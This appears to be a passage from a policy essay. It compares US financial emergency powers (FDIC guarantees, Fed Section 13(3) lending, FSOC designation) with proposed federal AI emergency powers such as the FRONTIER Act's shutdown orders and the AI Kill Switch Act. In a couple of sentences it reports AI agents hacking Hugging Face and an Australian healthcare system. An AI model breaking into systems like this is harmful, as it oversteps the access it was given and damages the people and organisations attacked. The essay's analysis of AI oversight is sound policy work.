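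The delay is a compromise because a firm that borrows in a panic may look weak, and immediate publication could scare off the borrowers the program is meant to help. Unlike borrowers in 2008, those since 2010 have known that their names would be published. GAO may audit the programs for problems such as favoritism and weak collateral, but may not assess whether they were good economic policy.

### The 2015 rule

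Congress told the Fed to write detailed rules "as soon as is practicable". The Fed proposed a draft in December 2013 and adopted the final version in November 2015, more than five years after the act. Several commenters on the draft warned that if a program could not save "a single and specific company", the Fed might put two failing companies into one program and call it broad.

The Federal Reserve (2015) closed the gap by setting three conditions for a broad-based program:

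- it must provide cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system
- its purpose must not be to help one or more specific companies avoid bankruptcy
- at least five borrowers must be eligible

All three must hold, so a program designed to save six failing companies would still be illegal. The rule also treats a borrower as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days, and lets the Fed use accounts and other documents to judge a firm insolvent. Each program ends after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary renew it. Yellen (2015), then the Fed's chair, wrote to Senator David Vitter that the Fed had also agreed to charge a penalty rate, one above the market rate in normal times.

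The Fed stated that the loans to Bear Stearns and AIG would be illegal under the new rule, but that it could still open programs like the Primary Dealer Credit Facility. If Ball is right, Lehman could probably have survived by borrowing from that facility. Such a loan might still be legal today, provided that the Fed did not judge Lehman insolvent and had not designed the program to save it. The new limits therefore restrict programs built for one company more than they restrict loans to a troubled company through a general program.

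### The FDIC's guarantees

Congress also narrowed the FDIC's powers in the same act. It limited the systemic risk exception to banks in receivership, so an industry-wide debt guarantee like the one in October 2008 now has to follow a separate procedure, set out in Sections 5611 and 5612 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code.

The FDIC and the Fed must first find in writing, each by a two-thirds vote, that there is a "liquidity event", that doing nothing would have serious adverse effects, and that the guarantees are needed. There are two kinds of liquidity event. One is a broad and exceptional fall in financial firms' ability to sell assets without an unusual discount, or to borrow against assets without putting up unusually large amounts of extra security. The other is an unusual and significant fall in their ability to borrow without security. The Treasury Secretary must also consent in writing.

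The Secretary, after consulting the President, sets the maximum amount of debt that the FDIC may guarantee. The President sends the plan to Congress, and the FDIC cannot issue guarantees until Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. Special rules speed up the process in the Senate, where a senator can move to take up the resolution from the fourth day after the request arrives, and debate lasts at most ten hours.

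Even on this fast track, the FDIC would normally have to wait several days, whereas in 2008 it announced its program on the day the Treasury Secretary signed the determination. Bank runs can do serious damage in four days. During the pandemic, Congress dealt with the problem by approving a guarantee program in advance, in a new subsection of the U.S. Code.

The Fed does not need a vote of Congress to make emergency loans. A commenter on the 2015 rule suggested that it seek one, but the Fed declined because Congress had imposed that condition on the FDIC and not on the Fed. Emergency lending can therefore start over a weekend, while an industry-wide debt guarantee probably cannot. For an AI emergency, a vote of Congress may be better suited to a power that lasts for months than to one that has to stop an attack already under way.

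### Emergency lending in 2020 and 2023

The new limits got their first serious test in March 2020, when COVID-19 disrupted financial markets. The Fed opened six programs under Section 13(3) that month, all with the Treasury Secretary's approval. Four supported much the same markets as the 2008 programs, including short-term company debt and money market funds. The other two were new and bought corporate bonds, one from the issuing companies and the other from investors.

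These programs easily met the requirement of broad eligibility, since any company with a good enough credit rating and substantial operations in the United States could qualify for the bond purchases. The Fed bought the bonds through a company it controlled, an arrangement it had also used for Bear Stearns. Congress had since banned using this arrangement to rescue a single firm, but had not banned it altogether.

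The Treasury also pledged $10 billion to each of five programs to absorb losses. The pledges helped the Fed meet the requirement to protect taxpayers, but they protected only the Fed's own accounts. The Congressional Research Service points out that the federal government would still have borne any losses.

In late March, the Congressional Research Service thought that a program for state or city governments might have trouble meeting the conditions of Section 13(3), such as the requirement that its purpose be to supply cash to the financial system. The Fed soon expanded its programs to support lending to cities and to small and medium-sized businesses. Congress had provided between $454 billion and $500 billion to back the Fed's programs, so the Fed was not acting against Congress's wishes. Still, the episode suggests that the phrase "liquidity to the financial system" limits the Fed only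 loosely.

In March 2023, the Fed used Section 13(3) again on the same weekend that regulators guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. The Bank Term Funding Program offered loans of up to one year to banks, savings associations and credit unions. Borrowers pledged safe securities, such as Treasury bonds, which the Fed counted at face value even if their market price was much lower.

Suppose a bank owned a bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for only $85 because interest rates had risen. The bank could borrow $100 from the Fed against the bond instead of selling it at a loss. Losses on such sales had alarmed Silicon Valley Bank's customers. If the bank later failed, the Fed could sell the bond for $85 and would have to claim the other $15 from the bank's remaining assets. The Treasury backed the program with up to $25 billion.

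The program was clearly broad, since thousands of institutions were eligible. It is less clear that it lent only against good collateral. The law requires the Fed to assign collateral a value consistent with sound risk management, but does not require it to use the market price. The securities were very unlikely to default, however, and a bank that could hold them to maturity would get back their full face value. The ban on lending to insolvent borrowers was also a weak limit. A bank whose paper losses exceeded its equity could still be paying its debts on time, and so would not count as insolvent unless the Fed judged it to be.

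### Too tight or too loose?

*Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis* (Walker, 2016) argues that Congress went too far. Walker, a retired banking lawyer who once worked for the Fed, believes the whole financial system would have crashed if Bear Stearns or AIG had failed. He would let the Fed lend to a single firm again, as long as the firm is solvent, has good collateral and pays a penalty rate. He would also let the FDIC guarantee bank debt without waiting for Congress. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed during the crisis and later became Treasury Secretary, also thought the act left too little authority for bailouts. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC at the time, thought the rules on the Fed should if anything be tighter.

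Bernanke, who made the loans to Bear Stearns and AIG, accepted that the Fed no longer needed the power to make them. The Dodd-Frank Act had created a replacement, the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company and wind it down much as it does with a bank. Long has doubts about how well this would work, partly because the money available at first is limited to 10 percent of the company's total assets. Lehman had about $600 billion of assets, so its limit would have been $60 billion. Ball thinks Lehman needed $88 billion just to stay open for some weeks or months, although winding a company down may take a different amount.

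Critics on the other side believe the Fed still has too much freedom. Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the Dodd-Frank Act "tried but failed to rein in the Fed's emergency lending authority". One concern is favoritism. For example, a 2008 program set a minimum loan size so high that mainly large investors could benefit from its cheap loans. Another is that officials in a crisis will always be tempted to save a failing firm if their powers might allow it. Discretion can also mislead investors. Some people think the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy was worse because the rescue of Bear Stearns had led markets to expect another one.

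The House passed bills to restrict Section 13(3) further in 2015 and again in the next Congress, but neither became law. Yellen warned that the 2015 bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". She objected to the proposed limits, not to those of 2010, which the Fed wrote into its own rule at the end of November 2015. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor and later its chair, thought the 2010 changes struck a reasonable balance. Congress had not amended the section again as of May 2026, according to the list of amendments in the U.S. Code's *Discount of obligations arising out of actual commercial transactions*.

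The Fed's actions in 2020 and 2023 give Hensarling's side some support, because the Fed found room within the new limits for corporate bonds, city governments and collateral valued above its market price. They also weaken the broadest warnings that the act left the Fed unable to fight a panic. They do not answer Walker's main concern, the near-collapse of a single large company outside the banking system, such as AIG. Neither episode involved such a company, so the replacement that Congress designed for that case was not tested.

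## How the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates firms

In September 2008 the Fed had to decide within days whether to lend to AIG, which it did not supervise. Congress wanted officials to know such companies better, and to make them safer, before the next crisis. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore allows FSOC to put a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a firm that lends without taking deposits, under the Fed's supervision. This decision is usually called designation.

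Unlike the systemic risk exception and Section 13(3), designation does not depend on a crisis. The council can designate a healthy company, which then has to follow stricter rules for as long as the designation lasts. The Fed must set requirements for the company's capital, borrowing, cash and risk management, and make it plan how it could be wound down if it failed. Under the U.S. Code, the Fed can also demand reports under oath.

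In July 2026, Treasury staff briefed the council on its artificial intelligence working group, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Readout* (2026). But the council can designate only companies whose business is mainly financial, which rules out AI developers.

### Ten seats and a two-thirds vote

The council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent member with insurance expertise. Five other officials, three of them state regulators, take part without a vote.

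A designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary's. The Secretary can therefore block a designation but cannot make one alone. With all ten seats filled, a designation takes seven votes, and with nine it takes six. The threshold may currently be six, since the Treasury's attendance lists for the July and September 2026 meetings include no insurance member.

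The council must find that a company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States." The threat may come from the effects of serious financial trouble at the company, or from its ordinary business, because of its size, its mix of activities or its ties to other firms. The word "could" makes this test easier to meet than the one for the systemic risk exception, which requires a finding that serious harm "would" follow. The act does not require the council to find that the company is likely to fail. It also does not define "threat," and the council has changed its position several times on how serious a threat must be.

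Before a final decision, the council must send the company a written notice explaining the proposal. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 30 days of the request, and the council must decide within 60 days of the hearing. A contested case can therefore last up to four months from the notice. If the company does not ask for a hearing, the limit is about 40 days. If designated, the company can challenge the decision in federal court within 30 days.

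The council must review each designation at least once a year. Ending one takes the same vote as making one, including a yes vote from the Treasury Secretary.

### Skipping the hearing in an emergency

The council can waive the advance notice and hearing if two-thirds of its members, including the Treasury Secretary, find this necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. It must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company then has 10 days to request a hearing. According to the law's text on Justia, the council must hold the hearing within 15 days of the request and give its final decision, with reasons, within 30 days of the hearing. The company would get a hearing within 25 days of being told and a decision within 55.

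The council has never designated a company this way, and it is hard to see when it would want to. If a large insurer were about to collapse, designation would put it under supervision but would not provide money, and stricter capital rules cannot help a company that already cannot pay its debts.

The procedure is a more promising template for AI than the power attached to it. An order to stop running a dangerous AI model might have to take effect before its developer could prepare a defense. A law could allow that and still guarantee a hearing within a fixed number of days. Twenty-five days may be too long for a company whose main product is switched off, so the deadlines would probably need to be shorter.

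### The four companies

The council issued its first rule and guidance in April 2012 and made all its designations under them. In June 2013 it proposed to designate two insurers, AIG and Prudential, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. AIG and GE Capital did not ask for hearings. Prudential did, but the council designated it anyway. The fourth company it designated, the insurer MetLife, also contested its own proposed designation and then sued.

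| Company | Designated | Time from proposal to decision | End of designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | About five weeks | Council vote, September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | About five weeks | Council vote, June 2016 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | About three and a half months | Council vote, October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | About three and a half months | Court ruling, March 2016; council dropped its appeal in January 2018 |

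The times in the table don't include the study that comes before a proposal, which is the longest part of the work. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of the council's review, 17 months before the final vote.

GE Capital's case is the best evidence that designation can work as Congress intended. The company sold much of its business and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the council then released it. Both the designation and the release came under President Obama. The chance to escape the extra rules probably gave GE Capital a reason to shrink, although its parent also had business reasons for leaving finance.

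Two of the other three designations ended under the first Trump administration. A judge struck down the third, MetLife's, so the council never had to find that the company had become safer. The council has not designated a company since, according to American Banker's March 2026 article *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

### Activities or companies?

The council has revised its interpretive guidance on how it intends to use its Section 113 power, but Congress has not rewritten the test in that section. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, says these revisions have followed changes of administration.

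The 2012 guidance focused on individual companies. One objection was that a designated insurer would have to pay for extra supervision while its rivals sold the same products without that cost.

In December 2019 the council adopted an activities-based approach. If several insurers were lending out their bonds and investing the cash in risky assets, the council would first ask insurance regulators to restrict the practice at every insurer. It would consider designating the largest insurer only if that failed. The approach treats competitors alike and relies on regulators who already know the industry, but it can be slow, and the council's recommendations to other regulators are not binding.

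The 2019 guidance also added a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely a company was to get into serious financial trouble. The council would use that likelihood to estimate the benefits of designation, and would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy, a higher bar than in 2012.

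On November 3, 2023, under President Biden, the council removed all of this. In its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), it argued that the activities-based approach would leave it waiting for other regulators while a danger grew, and that an official judgment about a company's chances of failure could start a run on that company. In a separate document, it broadened its definition of a threat to cover events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.

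The council also objected in 2023 that crises are too unpredictable for a useful cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a hypothetical company has one chance in 1,000 of collapsing in any year, and a collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If Fed supervision halved the chance of collapse, it would save an average of $500 million a year. If supervision cost $800 million a year, the council should not designate the company. But if the true chance of collapse is one in 300, supervision would save about $1.7 billion a year, well above its cost. When a company has never failed, nobody can reliably tell which probability is right.

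Opponents of designation also think these forecasts are hard. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, called predicting the effects of a nonbank's distress "an extremely difficult task" and concluded that designation inevitably means picking winners and losers. The 2023 council thought officials should be able to act even when they cannot estimate the danger, while Hill saw that uncertainty as a reason for restraint. The same disagreement would arise over dangerous AI systems, for which there are even fewer past failures to learn from.

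### The March 2026 proposal

On March 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 guidance. The proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would restore the activities-based approach, the cost-benefit analysis, the assessment of a company's chances of distress and the "severe damage" standard. The council would estimate the chances of distress assuming a weak economy and stress across the whole financial industry, and use the estimate to judge how much good a designation would do. It would not have to show that distress was likely.

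The council would also begin to count obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome financial regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. When it found a risk, it could write to the responsible regulator to ask how that agency planned to respond, and expect a written reply with a timetable.

The proposal's main addition is a way for companies under review to avoid designation. The council already studies a company in two stages and gives it at least 60 days' notice before voting on whether to start the second, more detailed stage. It would now use the first stage to identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days.

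This seems reasonable for a slow-building risk, since the public gets a safer company without a long legal fight. But it would add a lot of time. The 180 days would come before the detailed review, and they are longer than the four months the law allows for notice, hearing and decision. *Back to the Future* (Debevoise, 2026) predicts that designation will more clearly become a last resort, but that regulators may look harder at risky practices across whole markets.

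Some of the officials who now hold the power to designate firms doubt that it should exist. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the March meeting that designation of nonbanks was "ill-advised and flawed from the start" and that only Congress could fix it. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said that as a private attorney he had worked on MetLife's lawsuit against the council.

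The council has voted to replace its 2023 guidance, but the proposal does not appear to be final, so the 2023 guidance seems to remain in force. The public had until May 14 to comment. At its July 15 meeting, the council heard a summary of the comments and said it would keep working on the guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026), which covers the next meeting on September 29, records votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

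### Why the designations stopped

The same statute produced four designations in 18 months and then none for more than a decade. Changes in the council's voting members explain much of this, especially changes of Treasury Secretary, who must approve any designation and is replaced with each administration. They do not explain all of it, because the council also designated no firms under President Biden, even after it had removed the hurdles added in 2019.

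Time was probably part of the reason. The 2023 guidance took effect on January 16, 2024, almost three years after Biden took office and a year before he left. The last stage of MetLife's review alone had taken 17 months. The council had committed in 2019 to seek public comment before changing its guidance, and in 2023 going from proposal to final text took more than six months. This requirement makes the guidance more stable but takes up much of the time a new council has to act. The MetLife ruling may also have made officials more cautious.

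Use of the emergency powers has depended less on politics. Officials used Section 13(3) under Presidents Bush, Trump and Biden, and the systemic risk exception under Bush and Biden. In a panic, the harm from doing nothing is visible within days. A council that designates no firms may face no criticism until a company fails years later, by which time its members have usually left. An AI law that relied on officials to choose, in calm times, which developers need supervision would probably have the same problem, even if its emergency powers worked well.

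Congress avoided the problem for large banking companies by writing a size threshold into the law. Once a company's assets reach it, the stricter rules apply without a council vote. The FRONTIER Act would similarly define frontier AI models as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A fixed number is harder for a new administration to ignore, but size is a crude measure of danger. Lawmakers can also change the number, as Congress did in 2018 when it raised the main threshold for banking companies from $50 billion to $250 billion.

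## Emergency powers over AI in current law and in bills

FSOC cannot designate an AI developer, and neither the FDIC nor the Fed regulates one. If an American company's model became dangerous today, federal officials would have to rely on emergency laws that Congress wrote for wars, embargoes and shortages, and governors on laws meant mainly for floods and fires. Several bills would change this, and the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure.

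### What officials could do today

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the President can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The act does not define an emergency or require the President to find any particular facts. A declaration only makes available powers that Congress has put in more than a hundred other statutes, and the President must name the ones he is using. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but the President can veto that resolution.

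The most widely used of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block or regulate financial and commercial dealings. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in large part from abroad, and it covers only dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. President Biden used it in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and told the Treasury to restrict American investment there.

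The act could be powerful against a foreign developer, since the President could forbid American companies to do business with it. It is poorly suited to use against an American developer, which could still run its model and sell it to Americans even if the President could cut off its foreign customers. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a federal judge relied on that exemption in 2020 when he blocked an order against TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

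The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a declared emergency. It lets the President make companies put certain orders ahead of their other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities, when he considers this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

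The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for getting companies to produce things. A President could use it to make an AI company help repair hacked computer systems. He might also try to use the allocation power to take computing capacity away from a developer, but that would stretch a provision designed for shortages. Before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to the national defense, and a dangerous model might be neither.

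Governors have broader powers in some respects. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state laws define a disaster to include almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of them let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property after declaring a disaster. A governor could probably declare one if an AI system shut down hospitals, but the order might do little about a model running in another state.

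None of these laws requires a finding about an AI system. The President does not have to establish what a model can do, whether its developer still controls it, or whether a restriction would reduce the danger. A governor might have to show that lives are at risk, but not that switching off a particular model would save them. The laws therefore give officials wide discretion over some measures but no clear authority for the most obvious one, an order to stop running the model.

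The decision to declare a national emergency also depends on the views of one person. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", broadly a present or impending danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Covering internal use matters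 because a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

An order could shut a model down completely, restrict it for some users or some uses, or allow it to run only with specified safeguards. For example, the Secretary could stop a company from letting a model act on the open internet while leaving its chat service alone.

The process has two stages. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before the order, the developer would normally get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger were too imminent for these steps, the Secretary could skip them, but would have to explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

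A final order requires the full finding, in a written statement that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the statement must include a technical assessment that applies them to the case. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and no assessment is necessary without them, so a Secretary who wanted more freedom would have a reason not to publish them.

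The developer could ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, and the final order would have to wait for the result. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | Deadline for deciding the case, if the developer asked on March 11 |
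| April 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days |
| Mid-July | A final order issued just before April 15 lapses after 90 days |

A developer could shorten the first stage by asking for its hearing sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the case. If the decision came on March 20, the Secretary would have until about March 27 to issue a final order. Delaying the decision would not give the Secretary more time, because the Secretary could not issue a final order without it and the provisional order would still lapse on April 15.

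The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding for each renewal, based on the facts at that time. This avoids the weakness in the FDIC's 2009 extension of its guarantees, which was made without a new determination. But the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could stay switched off for years if the Secretary kept finding that the danger was imminent.

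Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any steps the developer could take to remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met or the risk was no longer imminent. A developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a slightly different copy. Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison.

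### Records and oversight

The Secretary would have to send an order to four congressional committees within three days of issuing or renewing it, with the reasons and any technical assessment. The Treasury Secretary has the same deadline under the systemic risk exception. The committees would also be notified within seven days of an order ending and receive a report on the use of the power at least twice a year.

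The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with some redactions, but not provisional orders. A provisional order could therefore be in force for six weeks without any official announcement. Secrecy might be justified if an announcement would show attackers a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed, but it would make less sense if millions of customers had already lost access to the model.

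The bill also lacks an equivalent of GAO's review of each systemic risk determination. GAO would report every year on the market for outside organizations that check developers' safety work, but not on emergency orders. Courts could review final orders, but they would decide whether an order was lawful, not necessarily whether it had worked. The twice-yearly reports would come from the Secretary, who issues the orders.

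Those outside organizations would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider an order and would not have to explain a decision not to act. The Fed's lending law also does not require an explanation for not acting.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would both grant and remove powers. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under Section 8 or another law that expressly refers to it. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

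Once the bill became law, a President who feared that an American model was out of control could not use the Defense Production Act to shut it down for that reason. He would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce, whom he could dismiss, to follow the bill's procedure. This would protect developers from an improvised order with no deadline or stated reasons, but it would also remove a fallback if the Secretary moved too slowly.

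How far the clause restrained a President would depend on the reason he gave for acting. He could still act for another reason, such as a foreign government's theft of a model or the military's need for the developer's computers. If the developer argued that this reason was a pretext, a court would have to decide whether imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. A President might also argue that Congress cannot limit his constitutional powers.

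The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, which might include heavy informal pressure. But a developer that gave in to such pressure would probably not sue, so the bill would not fully close the gap that GAO found in the unsigned bank rescues.

State governors would probably keep their disaster powers. The exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials. A separate section blocks new state obligations on developers only if they concern risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, this section is aimed at frontier-safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. A governor's order to switch off a model during a disaster seems to fall outside it.

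### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. Neither a hearing nor a vote appears to have taken place by early December.

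The main obstacle seems to be the limit on state laws, not the emergency power. On November 19, Trahan's office published a revised summary under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. A week later, the new bill text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but had not settled how to handle AI legislation.

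### A kill switch and a ban

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced it on July 23. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

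The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million the previous year from offering it to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill might not cover a similar breach, because that one began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue condition for emergency orders, and it would let the Secretary act before an incident occurred.

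The two bills would conflict if Congress passed them as written. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would seem to block a Homeland Security shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk, unless the Kill Switch Act referred to Section 8. Lieu still wanted his bill passed before the end of the year. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill may do better in the next Congress.

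The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.), would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

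Under this bill, Congress itself would decide that the danger justified a pause for the whole industry, so no official would have to make an emergency determination or examine a particular model. The drawback is that the pause would end when the agency had written its rules, without requiring a finding that the danger had passed, and safe projects would have to wait as long as dangerous ones. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since, according to Gioino.

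### Sanders declares an emergency

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, and no vote followed. He plans to reintroduce his bill next year, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders's evidence included disruptions to air travel and banking, a British statement about a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and an Australian statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's healthcare system. He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Sanders acknowledged that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but said he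 would rather be "safe than sorry".

Some of these concerns could support an order under Section 8, if the Secretary could link them to a particular model and show that the danger was present or impending. Sanders also worries about jobs, privacy and democracy, but job losses would not meet the bill's test, however large. A chance of extinction decades from now would be hard to call imminent. People most worried about that risk may therefore find a ban more useful than an emergency power, because they want the government to act well before the danger is close.

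The Cato Institute replied that declaring an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment, making people less willing to listen when a real one comes. It compared the speech with earlier fears about the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 language model GPT-2. Y2K is a weak example because programmers spent years fixing the bug before it could do much damage, and there is little evidence yet that the speech has made anyone less willing to act. But the warning applies more strongly to formal declarations, which would lose much of their force if officials used them for every serious worry about AI.

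### Cato's case for limits in advance

Cato had accepted in October that a dangerous AI system might justify emergency powers, but it wanted lawmakers to limit those powers before anyone used them. Its main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato thinks these changes came too late and were more partisan than they needed to be.

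Cato announces four reforms and numbers three, although the last covers both the length and the scope of an emergency:

- **An objective trigger.** Governors should need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unchecked warning should not be enough.
- **Legislative approval.** A declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
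- **Limits on duration and scope.** Each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. The law should list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking property.

Cato wrote mainly about governors, but its tests are also useful for Section 8. The bill does well on scope, since the Secretary can restrict a frontier model but cannot take over the company. It has fixed time limits and requires new evidence for each renewal. Its trigger is only partly objective, because the Secretary decides whether it has been met and may not need a technical assessment. The bill does not require legislative approval of an order, so Congress would have to pass a new law to end one.

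A vote within 14 days might be hard to arrange in states whose legislatures meet for only part of the year, and lawmakers might approve whatever a frightened governor asked for. But Cato's proposal avoids the delay built into the FDIC's industry-wide guarantees, because an AI order could take effect at once and lapse later if Congress did not support it. For the FRONTIER Act, the first renewal would be a natural point for that vote, since the order would have been in force for up to four and a half months and Congress would have the Secretary's written reasons.

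## How the law defines the emergency

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a numerical threshold, which a police officer with a radar gun can apply without deciding whether the driver was dangerous. To apply a rule against reckless driving, the officer has to judge the road, the weather and the traffic, and another sensible officer might disagree. Lawyers call wording such as "reckless" open-textured. An open-textured trigger for an emergency power is a legal test that officials can apply only by using judgment.

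The three main financial tests all use broad terms that officials must interpret. None sets a threshold for withdrawals, losses or falling prices. The FRONTIER Act includes numbers in its test, and Cato wants AI emergencies to have objective triggers, but numbers can settle only part of what officials have to decide.

### Three tests without numbers

Before declaring an emergency, officials need to know how bad and how likely the harm must be, and what to compare it with. The financial laws partly specify these standards.

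| Power | Test | How severe? | How likely? | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk exception | Following the least-cost rule "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" | "Serious," with no measure | "Would," with no stated level of confidence | The cheapest way of handling the bank |
| Section 13(3) | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Not stated | Not stated | Normal times, presumably |
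| FSOC designation | A company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States" | "Threat," with no measure | "Could," with no minimum probability | Not stated |

The systemic risk exception has the most precise test because officials must compare two ways of handling the same failure. Suppose they expect a least-cost resolution to cost the economy $30 billion and full protection of depositors to cost it $10 billion. The $20 billion difference is less than a tenth of one percent of annual national output. The law doesn't specify whether that is serious, or whether officials must be 60 or 95 percent sure of it. In 2023, Treasury staff advised only that depositors at other banks "might" withdraw their money, although the statute uses "would."

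The phrase "unusual and exigent" in Section 13(3) describes the state of the world, not the effects of a loan. "Unusual" implies a comparison with the past, and "exigent" means urgent. Officials have met this requirement in a pandemic, a market crash and a run on regional banks. FSOC has tried to fill the gaps in its own test with guidance, which it has rewritten as administrations changed.

### One bank or every bank?

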